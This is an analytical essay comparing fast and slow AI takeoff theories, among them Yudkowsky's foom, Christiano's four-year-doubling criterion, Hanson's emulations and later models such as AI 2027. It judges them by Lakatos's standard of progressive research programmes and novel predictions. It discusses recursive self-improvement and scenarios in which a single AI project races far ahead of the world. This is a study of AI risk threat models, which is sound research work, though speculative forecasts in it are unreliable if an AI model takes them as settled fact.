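# Judging fast and slow AI takeoff theories by their record of novel predictions

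## The dispute over how fast AI takeoff will be

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Since 2008 a small group of researchers has argued in public about how long that period will last and what the world will look like when it begins. Those on the fast side, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect takeoff to last hours to months, without years of AI-driven transformation beforehand. Gradualists, such as Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expect a slow takeoff, in which weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest AI arrives.

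A "slow" takeoff, as Christiano uses the term, would take a few years, not a century, and he thinks it would mean that AI changes the world sooner than in a fast one. The essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with two curves that reach superintelligence on the same date, with the gradual curve above the abrupt one until then. Yudkowsky rejects this drawing. He objects in his replies to Christiano, published as a transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), that the date depends on which theory is right. In his version of the graph, the gradual curve starts to climb shortly before the abrupt one peaks, and it reaches its own peak later.

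### Four separate questions

Much of the confusion arises because people use "speed" to mean several things. One is how long takeoff lasts. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, calls a rise over years or decades soft and a rise over minutes, days or months hard. The length depends heavily on the chosen starting point. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built an economic model of takeoff, measures from when AI could do 20% of jobs to when it could do all of them, and his central estimate is about three years.

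Whether progress is discontinuous is a separate question from how fast it is. Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, uses "discontinuous" only for a switch to a new mode of growth, visible as a step in AI's ability or in its rate of improvement. Progress along a single steepening curve can be extremely fast without any such step. Guns improved continuously. The early ones were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, the musket and the rifle each added an improvement. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity because a chain reaction could not happen until several breakthroughs were in place.

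The dispute is also about locality, meaning whether one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. The whole AI industry could grow very fast with no firm more than a few months ahead. According to Hanson, a leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and less when information leaks to competitors or when everyone builds to shared standards.

Timelines are estimates of when advanced AI will arrive. Someone can expect it in five years or in fifty and believe in either a fast or a slow takeoff, so a forecaster who was right about the date may still be wrong about the speed.

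### The two statements

Yudkowsky put the fast view most plainly in late 2008, when he expected a "fast, local increase in capability", over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, that would leave one AI far smarter than anything else. That AI could then quickly develop technology that would take humans decades. He and others call this "foom". In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) describes the classic version as one in which a small team with very little computing power has a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months.

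About ten days after that statement, Yudkowsky wrote that his core argument did not need a one-week rise and would still hold if the foom lasted two years. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that the foom would still be local, and that keeping a project secure for two years is hard but not unheard of. A two-year rise is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definitions, so his view seems to depend more on the foom being local than on it taking only hours or weeks.

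In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He likewise predicts an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output was doubling about every 25 years, or growing nearly 3% a year, when Astral Codex Ten explained the criterion in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance to a fast takeoff instead.

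A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out what Christiano's criterion requires if AI can substitute perfectly for human labour. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 1, as total output then grows from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the small shortfall, and the criterion is just met. If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only a third of human output, and the total has risen by only about a third in the previous four years. The criterion then fails even though AI output followed a smooth exponential, because the test measures how steep growth is.

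World output depends on how widely people use AI as well as on what it can do. Yudkowsky argues that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for longer than the gap between an AI that can drive and one that can end the world, so he expects growth to stay near 5% a year until the world ends abruptly. Christiano's criterion still has the merit that Yudkowsky accepted it as a point of difference. He told Christiano he was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first. In a page for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo looked for past violations of the analogous pattern in world output. He ruled out one candidate, the growth after 1300, on a technicality, because an earlier doubling had already occurred and output had fallen in between.

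Taken literally, the statements are compatible. The economy could double over four years and a single project could then pull far ahead in two weeks, which would make both men's statements true. They disagree because Yudkowsky also denies that the four-year doubling will happen.

### Yudkowsky and recursive self-improvement

Yudkowsky starts from the history of what he calls optimization, the production of designs that would almost never arise by chance. Natural selection produced animals, and human brains produced technology, but these products did little to change the processes that made them. Genes seldom alter how selection works, and science has left the human brain with the same parts it had when farming began. An AI able to rewrite its own code would be changing the system that produces its designs. Yudkowsky also argues that because selection turned something like a chimpanzee into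 a species that builds nuclear plants without adding very many genes, some modest changes to a mind's design must open up a great many domains at once. AI developers might stumble on such a change before weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy.

Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI improves its own ability to improve AI, so that gains lead to further gains. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) traces the idea to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. For example, an AI might start with an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, and gain 10 from its first round of work on itself. How fast its ability grows after that depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before.

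| Each gain, relative to the previous one | Ability after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 times as large | 165 | 188 | 199 |
| The same size | 200 | 300 | 600 |
| 1.1 times as large | 259 | 673 | 11,739 |

In the top row, returns diminish and the AI never reaches 200. In the bottom row, growth compounds at 10%. Yudkowsky drew the same contrast with equations. Constant effort from outside produces linear growth, y = mt. If the output goes back into the effort, then dy/dt = my, and y grows exponentially, as e^(mt). Because a small difference in returns separates stagnation from explosion, he expected a self-improving AI to go either flat or foom. In a passage Martin quotes, Yudkowsky calls it unlikely that returns would diminish at exactly the rate needed for gradual growth.

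But the table doesn't show how long each round takes. Fifty rounds would take under two months if each lasted a day, but more than four years if each lasted a month, which is enough time for Christiano's slower doubling. Compounding alone is also not new, since the world economy has compounded for centuries. A fast takeoff needs short rounds or returns that keep rising, and self-improvement does not by itself imply either. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed the speed of takeoff in terms of the effort going into improving the system and the system's resistance to improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to the relevant chapter, explains that his feedback loop begins at a "crossover", when much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom thought a fast or medium takeoff was the likely result. *Lossy self-improvement*, a recent essay on the blog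 Interconnects, accepts that AI is already speeding up AI research but denies that a fast takeoff follows.

Martin's own objection seems to me the one that bites.

Both sides agree that an AI at human level would improve very quickly, so self-improvement is little evidence about how AI will reach that level. A jump would require the ability to self-improve to appear suddenly, as a chain reaction does at critical mass, and that claim needs separate evidence.

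### Hanson, Christiano and where they part

Hanson doubts that a few people with a few ideas can get far ahead of everyone else. His test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. If improving the tools that improve tools led to runaway success, Engelbart's group should have had it. Instead, the group lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thinks this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community. He applies this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its few most important and least modular features, from its content, its many small, modular ones. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, but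 he thought even this would be nowhere near enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky disputed how much improvement was needed. He estimated that advanced nanotechnology was two to six orders of magnitude beyond the critical point, which would itself take some years of work to reach.

Christiano's case relies less on a theory of minds. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy. Developers and investors want useful AI, so they will not leave large, easy improvements unmade. This is also his answer to the argument from chimpanzees, since evolution was not selecting them for science or technology, and a trait that is not being optimized can change abruptly. He also says that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepts that precursors will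 exist but denies that they will matter much. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, for example, it was nearly critical but produced very little power. The two disagree about whether 95% of the technology produces close to 95% of the effect.

The two gradualists, Hanson and Christiano, differ more than the shared label suggests. Hanson expected the big change to come through emulations, which are software copies of human brains, and he thought historical trends pointed to a global transition lasting several years, sometime in the next century. Christiano expects it to come from AI that developers build and improve directly, and he disagrees with many of Hanson's detailed claims about how messy intelligence is and how many parts it has. For Hanson, the "real sticking point" was locality. Christiano's criterion does not include locality, and a world could meet that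 criterion and still have one dominant laboratory. Evidence against brain emulation or against Hanson's view of architecture therefore does not undermine most of Christiano's argument.

### The texts, and the case for looking at a track record

Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged opening posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in June 2008 and held the main debate there that November and December. According to LessWrong's guide to the exchange, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they debated again live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson wrote a further post in 2014. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and MIRI's book of the debate both appeared in 2013. Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018. He and Yudkowsky argued over it on 14 September 2021, and transcripts of that and related conversations appeared in November and December. In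 2022 the two recorded their odds on when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for secondary-school students.

Old predictions are worth studying because the parties can't settle the dispute simply by waiting. On Yudkowsky's account, life goes on more or less as usual until it stops, and nobody may be left to check who was right. The doubling Christiano predicts would be visible, but its absence so far does little to show which of them is right, because neither expected it before AI became very powerful.

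Analogies have not settled the question either. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* likens that part of the debate to tennis, with Christiano citing the Industrial Revolution and chess engines and Yudkowsky answering with the Wright brothers and the atomic bomb. The essay concludes that there are enough comparisons to support any answer. Either side can also interpret events to fit its theory in hindsight. Yudkowsky guaranteed in 2021 that after any fast takeoff people would be able to look back, find earlier systems that foreshadowed it and call the history continuous. Proponents of fast takeoff can likewise pick out a sudden gain on one task and call it a small foom.

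Predictions made beforehand leave less room for this. The theories have implications for events short of takeoff because they rest on claims about how AI works: how much depends on a few deep insights, how far one team's results carry over to another's, and whether useful systems have useful precursors. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging scientific theories by whether they predict new facts. He also distinguished the central claims that a theory's followers protect from the assumptions they are willing to give up. A failed forecast about neural networks may discredit only the assumption that linked it to takeoff, and not the theory's central claims.

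## Progressive and degenerating research programmes, and how the takeoff theories fit them

The philosopher Imre Lakatos developed his standard in reply to Karl Popper. Popper held that people treat a theory scientifically only if they say in advance which observation would make them give it up. In *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), Lakatos objected that good scientists rarely do this. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, astronomers already knew that it could not properly account for the moon's motion. They kept working with it, and Lakatos thought they were right to.

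### What a failed prediction refutes

Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation imply nothing on their own about what an astronomer will see tonight. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, a prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are and how fast they move. It usually needs others about the telescope and the atmosphere. Let C stand for the theory's central claims, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. A failed prediction then supports the following argument, which logicians call modus tollens:

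1. If C, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
2. O did not happen.
3. Therefore at least one of C, A₁, A₂, … and Aₙ is false.

The conclusion does not show which claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes this as a general limit on testing, because a hypothesis has observable consequences only when combined with other beliefs. The auxiliary assumptions will often be at fault because there are many of them. If there are ten, each independently 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%.

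In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) gives a case in which blaming the theory would have been a mistake. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5 and concluded in 1860 that Prout's idea had no foundation. But his result contradicts Prout only if chlorine purified by every known chemical method is a single pure element. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school showed that atoms can be chemically identical but differ in weight. Ordinary chlorine is a mixture of roughly three parts of weight 35 to one part of weight 37, which averages 35.5.

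### Core, belt and heuristics

Lakatos concluded that we should appraise research programmes. A research programme is a series of theories that share a hard core of central claims, which its followers decline to give up. Around the core they build a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos used the term "negative heuristic" for the rule against treating a failed prediction as a refutation of the core.

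The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt, and Lakatos thought it mattered more than the anomalies. Newton began with one point-like planet moving round a fixed, point-like sun. His third law rules out a fixed sun, so he let both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, made them spin and let the planets pull on one another. He made the early changes for theoretical reasons rather than in response to observations, and he knew his first models were false. In Lakatos's account, he started to look more anxiously at the facts only when he let the planets pull on one another.

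Lakatos also used an invented case in his lectures, in which a planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian suggests that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, calculates where that planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope shows nothing, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite finds no cloud, he blames the theory behind its instruments. He never blames Newton's theory, but each step adds a testable claim, and if one of these claims turns out to be true, Lakatos counts the whole sequence as a success.

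### The two conditions for progress

Two conditions are meant to keep this from becoming a licence for stubbornness. Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, considers a series of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, … in which each theory changes the belt to deal with an anomaly and keeps at least the unrefuted content of the one before. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts "some novel, hitherto unexpected fact". It is also empirically progressive if observation confirms some of these predictions. A series is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise.

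Predicting more of what has already been observed does not count as progress, as when someone who has seen one white swan predicts that the next will be white too. Anyone can check by logic alone, on the day a theory is published, whether it predicts anything new, but confirmation may take indefinitely long. In his 1968 paper, Lakatos required new content at every step but confirmation only intermittently, so a programme can go a long time without a confirmed prediction and still be progressive.

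Degeneration alone does not refute a programme. On Lakatos's definition, a theory is refuted only when a rival predicts facts that the old theory made improbable or ruled out, explains what the old theory got right, and has some of its extra predictions confirmed. The second condition is hard to state precisely. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, reviews Adolf Grünbaum's proof that Popper's definitions of "more content" do not work, because two theories that contradict each other each have consequences that the other lacks, so neither contains the other. Worrall suggests that the successor need only imply a close approximation to the old law. For example, Galileo held that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, while Newton's theory makes the acceleration Gm/r², where m is the earth's mass and r is the distance to its centre. During a fall from the tower of Pisa,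 r changes by about 56 metres in 6.4 million, so the acceleration changes by about 0.002%, too little for Galileo to have noticed.

Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. Before Newton, most people took comets for warnings from God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's had them moving in straight lines. Newton's theory allowed some comets to move in ellipses and come back. In 1705 Edmond Halley used it to predict that the comet would return in 1758, and it came back after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos embellished the story by saying that Halley had calculated the return to the minute. Halley gave only the year, and Alexis Clairaut's later calculation missed the comet's closest approach to the sun by about a month. Still, no rival theory could have produced Halley's prediction.

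Lakatos used Marxism as his example of a degenerating programme. He lists four of its predictions: that the working class would become absolutely poorer, that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrially developed society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with each other. These predictions were bold but failed, and Marxists explained each failure afterwards. For example, they accounted for rising wages with a theory of imperialism, and found explanations for the uprisings in Berlin in 1953 and Budapest in 1956. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marxism began as theoretically progressive but empirically degenerating, and later stopped making new predictions.

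He had a personal stake in his choice of example. He had been a committed Stalinist in Hungary, and according to the same entry he later wanted a standard that would exclude Soviet Marxism from science. Events can also quickly reverse verdicts reached under his standard. In 1974 his student Peter Urbach, working closely with him, judged that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people were scoring far above their own parents and grandparents, which heredity could not explain.

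### Neptune, Vulcan and the kinds of ad hoc repair

By the 1820s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following its predicted orbit. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) describes the two available responses. Friedrich Bessel questioned the core by suggesting that gravity might depart from Newton's inverse-square law, but experiments had ruled out his version of this idea by the 1840s. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently changed the protective belt instead. They dropped the assumption that Uranus was the outermost planet and calculated the mass and position of another one beyond it. Observers found Neptune on 23 September 1846, within a degree of the predicted position.

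Mercury's orbit also failed to fit Newton's theory. Its closest point to the sun shifts by 43 arc seconds a century more than the theory predicts, or one degree in about 8,400 years. Science News' *Trust in gravity isn’t always the best astronomy policy* notes that Le Verrier had struggled with Mercury's orbit even before the discovery of Neptune. He eventually proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Astronomers still kept Newton's theory for decades, until Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arc seconds without an extra planet. Lakatos at first counted only previously unknown facts as novel, which would have given Einstein no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit, but he later accepted a wider definition.

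The same man proposed both repairs, and they had the same form. Both were theoretically progressive, because each predicted where observers would find something new. Astronomers could not have known from the reasoning alone that one would succeed and the other fail. The Vulcan episode also shows that defending a core can be reasonable for half a century and still be wrong.

People often use "ad hoc" as an insult, but in its plain sense it means only that someone introduced an assumption to solve a particular problem. Worrall points out that Neptune was ad hoc in this sense, and harmlessly so, because astronomers could check for the planet independently of the trouble with Uranus. Lakatos had three narrower faults in mind:

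- The repair adds nothing that anyone can test. The usual example is the epicycle in ancient astronomy. Mars generally drifts eastward against the stars but sometimes stops and turns back, and astronomers reproduced this by placing Mars on a small circle carried round a larger one. On the usual telling, the small circle predicted nothing else.
- The repair adds something testable, but no observation bears it out. Vulcan belongs here.
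- The repair makes a correct new prediction but doesn't follow from the programme's plan. Lakatos gave as an example Max Planck's first correction to an existing formula for heat radiation.

Suppose a gradualist expects AI to raise economic growth by a certain year, and growth does not change. If he replies that AI has transformed the economy in ways no statistic captures, he has only redefined "transformed". He could instead blame regulation and predict that growth will rise first where rules are lightest. That would be a new testable prediction, like Le Verrier's predictions of Neptune, which astronomers found, and Vulcan, which they did not. But if gradualism gave him no particular reason to suspect regulation, most of the credit for a success would belong to whatever view of regulation he borrowed.

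### Finding the cores of the takeoff theories

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano did not label their claims as core or belt, so a reader has to reconstruct the division. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, warns that Lakatos thought this possible only with hindsight, and that without clear rules the choice of material can be arbitrary. He also agrees with Alan Musgrave's objection that Newtonians never all decided to treat their core as irrefutable. A reasonable rule for the takeoff debate, used below, is to count a claim as core if the author's conclusion depends on it and he kept it when he conceded other points.

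| Author | Hard core | Auxiliary assumptions | What they predict together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Modest changes to a mind's design can open up many domains at once. Self-improvement brings returns large enough to outrun the rest of the world. The gains stay within one project. | Insight into how minds work matters more than computing power. Weaker precursors earn little, partly because regulators hold them back. | A small team can take the lead. World output does not double over four years beforehand. |
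| Hanson | Ability consists mostly of many small, modular pieces of content. No small group gets far ahead of a world that trades and copies. Past changes in the growth rate are the best guide to the next. | People will be able to copy brains before they can design minds. AI teams can use one another's content. | Brain emulations come first. Many projects advance together. |
| Christiano | A slightly worse AI precedes any very capable one and has nearly as large an effect. Where many people compete to improve something valuable, they leave few large, easy gains. | Businesses adopt AI soon after it becomes useful. Investors see its value early. Output statistics register its effects. | World output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Progress is steady on tasks that developers work hard at. |

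Some of these placements are easy to defend. Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the foom took two years, but he kept the claim that the foom would be local. Duration therefore belongs in his protective belt, although many people regard it as the defining feature of a fast takeoff.

The size of the returns is a harder case. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the assumption that a self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond humans. He cites a model of Bostrom's in which the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, but a system is a thousand times as intelligent after only 17.9, and the curve becomes infinite at month 18. Nearly all of that growth is due to acceleration. If intelligence simply kept doubling every 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain would take more than six years. A thousandfold gain within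 Yudkowsky's two years would need a doubling about every 2.4 months. Yudkowsky can therefore give up any particular growth curve, but his conclusion requires very large returns.

Thorstad's main evidence against such returns is that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up the pace of Moore's law, the regular doubling of what chips can do, only by using vastly more money and labour. This weighs against Yudkowsky, but less than it may seem to, because a self-improving AI would add to the research labour, and the dispute is over whether that addition outpaces the growing difficulty. Thorstad allows that artificial researchers might have advantages over human ones.

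The four-year doubling lies outside the core of Christiano's theory, although it has become the usual definition of slow takeoff. It follows from the core only on the assumption that businesses adopt AI quickly. If regulators kept useful AI out of most industries and the doubling never came, he could reasonably blame that assumption. He would then need to show the effect somewhere that regulators had not restricted AI.

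Hanson's emulations are the hardest case to classify. He told Yudkowsky that the real sticking point was locality, which suggests that emulation belongs in the belt, where the table puts it. Yet he reasoned at length about a world run by emulations, and someone could fairly call that his main forecast. If emulation is in the core, the arrival of any other kind of powerful AI first would come close to refuting his programme, but if it is in the belt, that would count as one failed prediction. Allan's worry about arbitrary selection is justified here, since the verdict on Hanson could depend largely on how the person judging him classifies emulation.

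The three also have something like positive heuristics, though none as definite as Newton's. When there is an apparent jump in ability, Christiano looks for the worse version that came before and for how much effort people had been putting into that task. Hanson looks for a comparable episode in economic history and for the accumulated content behind the result. Yudkowsky looks for a feedback loop or a threshold. His 2013 paper on intelligence explosion went furthest towards a research plan, because it proposed working out the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

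### Whether Hanson and Christiano share a programme

A research programme requires a shared core, but Hanson and Christiano mainly share a conclusion. The best case for treating gradualism as a single programme is that both reject the sudden local leap and reason like economists about competition and accumulated small improvements. But Christiano could accept that a simple architecture with very little hand-built content will produce powerful AI, as long as earlier and worse versions of it are nearly as useful. The same result would count strongly against Hanson's view that ability is mostly content.

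Hanson's and Christiano's views can differ even on growth. In 2008 Hanson estimated from earlier transitions that the world economy, which he took to be doubling about every 15 years, could come to double every month or faster. Suppose it moves to monthly doubling over three years, with the growth rate rising by a constant percentage. In the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, output grows by only about 30% rather than doubling. Christiano's criterion therefore fails, even though the whole world has grown together and no project has pulled ahead, as Hanson expected.

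It is better to treat Hanson's and Christiano's theories as two programmes with a common opponent. Merging them would let a gradualist claim both men's successes while dismissing each man's failures as his alone. Likewise, on the fast side, anyone who credits Yudkowsky with one of Bostrom's correct predictions should also count Bostrom's mistakes against Yudkowsky.

### Who inherits the later models

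Three later works test this sorting. In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, AI gradually takes over tasks as computing power and software improve. In 2025, researchers at Forethought, where Davidson then worked, asked whether AI that automates AI research could set off explosive software progress without more chips. *AI 2027*, published the same year by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over research inside one American company and superintelligence arrives within about a year.

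| Claim | Davidson 2023 | Forethought 2025 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI approaches human level along steady trends | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated research then greatly speeds up progress | Yes, alongside more chips and spending | Quite possibly, even without more chips | Yes |
| One project gets far ahead | Not modelled | Possible | Ahead by months |
| AI transforms the economy first | Largely | Not required | No |

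Davidson's model is a fairly natural continuation of Christiano's programme. It turns the claim that worse AI comes first into a measurable interval, and it develops the protective belt much as a positive heuristic should, by replacing a rough picture with a more detailed one. The model also includes recursive self-improvement, but that alone does not place it in Yudkowsky's programme, since Christiano expected recursive self-improvement too.

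Forethought's work is harder to assign to one programme. Its researchers estimate r, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. They consider a case where AI does all the research, computing power is fixed and research effort rises in step with software efficiency. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last, so growth is exponential. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the one before, so growth is faster than exponential. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, so growth slows. This is recognisably Yudkowsky's choice between flat and foom, with a measurable number in place of a guess about minds. But the estimates of r come from the history of ordinary research, and the argument doesn't depend on a few deep insights.

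*AI 2027* departs from both sides. In its scenario, world output does not double over four years before superintelligence arrives, so Christiano's criterion fails. But the leading company is ahead because of its computing power and automated researchers, not because a small team found a clever design, and a rival is only months behind. *AI 2027* and the Forethought work seem closest to a third programme, which combines Christiano's account of how AI reaches human level with something like Yudkowsky's account of what happens next.

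Which side gets credit can depend on how we classify Forethought. If one company's AIs came to do nearly all of its research and its progress sped up several times over, while world output still grew at 3% a year, this would support the claim about returns to automated research, which Yudkowsky made early and Forethought made precise. It would count against Christiano's expectation that the economy changes first, though the trends leading up to it might still bear out what he said about steady progress. But someone who files Forethought under gradualism because it extrapolates trends would record a success for the slow side, while someone who files it under the fast side because it forecasts an intelligence explosion would record a success for that side.

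After Newton's success, some French physicists reinterpreted gravity in the terms of Descartes, who had held that the universe is a clockwork in which things move only by pushing one another. Lakatos dismissed this as a linguistic exercise because it led to no new facts, and he gave Descartes no credit for Newton's success. By the same reasoning, an older takeoff theory gets credit for a later model's successful prediction only if the theory's core helped to produce it. Describing the result in the theory's vocabulary afterwards is not enough. If the older theory does get credit, the later model's failures must count against it too.

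### Whether the name fits

"Research programme" is arguably too grand a name for forecasts by a few people. Lakatos contrasted Newton with people like Robert Hooke, who found a first rough model but lacked the tenacity or ability to develop it. Much of the takeoff debate before 2023 looks more like Hooke's work, with striking first models and many analogies but few improved versions. The link between theory and prediction is also looser. Refuting a theory by modus tollens requires a prediction that follows from it, but Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to the fast takeoff he argued against, so a fast takeoff would make his views less credible without strictly refuting them.

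The argument on the other side is that Lakatos used the term widely. He called Marxism and Freud's psychology research programmes, and Prout's programme began with one anonymous paper. He even applied the idea to Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction, which was philosophy and mathematics and predicted no observations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos judged that Carnap's programme had degenerated because Carnap set out to show how evidence supports scientific theories and ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The number of followers didn't matter to Lakatos either, because he held that a theory's scientific value is independent of who believes it. He also asked critics to be lenient with young programmes, which may take decades to produce their first successes. Paul Feyerabend replied that a standard that allows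 so much time can hardly forbid anything.

The term "research programme" fits the takeoff theories well enough to be useful, and it fits the quantitative work since 2023 better than the original debates. Applying the two conditions for progress requires only dated versions of a theory and a record of what each version predicted, and all three authors left at least some of this material. It is much less certain where the hard core of each theory ends. A judgement that a programme is degenerating should therefore stay the same if a reader draws that boundary in another reasonable place. A judgement on Hanson fails this test if it changes when emulation is moved from the core to the protective belt.

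## What makes a prediction novel and how much it should count

Both of Lakatos's conditions for progress depend on novel predictions, and philosophers have used "novel" in at least three senses. A fact is temporally novel if nobody knew it when the theory appeared. It is use-novel if the theory's author did not use it to build the theory. It is comparatively novel if the theory's main rival does not predict it. Lakatos originally combined temporal and comparative novelty.

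### Mercury's orbit as a test case

Einstein's explanation of Mercury's orbit shows that a fact can be novel in one of the three senses but not in another. When he completed general relativity in 1915, astronomers had known about the orbit's unexplained shift for more than fifty years, so the fact was not temporally novel. Yet it seems to support his theory strongly. In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) argues that the order in which theory and evidence arrive cannot matter in itself, because it may be an accident. If astronomers had first measured Mercury's orbit accurately in 1920, the theory and the fact would have been the same.

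Elie Zahar proposed a wider definition in 1973, partly to deal with this case. He argued that Einstein had not used Mercury's orbit to build his theory, which would make the fact use-novel. But Douglas and Magnus note in *State of the field* that John Earman and Clark Glymour later disputed Zahar's account. Einstein's work is well documented and scholars still disagree about what he used, so they will struggle to establish what a blogger had in mind in 2008. The philosopher Alan Musgrave also objected that if two scientists reached the same theory, but only one used a certain fact to build it, the fact would support the theory only for the other.

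Worrall avoids this problem by asking whether anyone needed the fact to build the theory, whatever its author actually did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) illustrates this with the apparent backward motion of the planets. Copernicus's central idea, that the planets orbit the sun, implies this motion, because the earth will sometimes overtake Mars, which will then seem to move backwards. Ptolemy's central idea, that everything circles the earth, does not imply it, and his followers needed the observations to choose their epicycles. The backward motion therefore supports Copernicus more than Ptolemy, even though astronomers had known about it since antiquity.

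Mercury's orbit was also comparatively novel, because Newton's theory gave the wrong figure. But this depends on which version of the rival theory we choose, because Robert Dicke and others later constructed a version of classical physics that gives the right figure. Musgrave still preferred the comparative sense. Worrall objects that it has odd consequences when both theories succeed. Newton's and Einstein's theories both correctly account for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow change caused by the wobble of the earth's axis. On Musgrave's view, the precession supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein's appeared, although neither the wobble nor Newton's theory had changed. Worrall concludes that the precession supports both theories and gives no reason to prefer either.

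That is a good objection to a general account of evidence, but it matters little when choosing between rival theories. A fact that supports Yudkowsky's and Christiano's theories equally may be a reason to believe something they share, but it can't help us choose between them. For the takeoff debate, then, a novel prediction is best understood as one that would not have followed from rival theories or common opinion. The other two senses still help show whether someone really predicted a fact or fitted the theory to it later.

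The evolution of human intelligence doesn't count as a novel prediction for Yudkowsky in any of the three senses. Everyone already knew about it, he built his argument partly on it, and Christiano can explain it too. The growth transitions of economic history don't count as one for Hanson either, because he used them to estimate the next transition.

### Why the date of a prediction might matter

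Predictivism is the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. Fitting a theory to a known fact is called accommodation. In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes imagines choosing between two financial advisers who can each explain every price change of the past five years. One published his account before the five years began, and the other published hers after they ended. Most people would rather give their money to the first.

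Patrick Maher devised a purer case with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, reports the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results before the first toss, with heads as the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both now make the same claim about all 100 tosses, and the same 99 results support it, but the second person's prediction of the last toss deserves far more trust. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly by luck is about one in 630 billion billion billion, so even a reader who began by giving this person a one-in-a-million chance of having a reliable method should now be almost certain of it.

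Marc Lange then changed the example so that the tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. The advantage nearly disappears, because anyone can see the pattern and continue it. A successful prediction is most informative when we can't see for ourselves what connects the facts.

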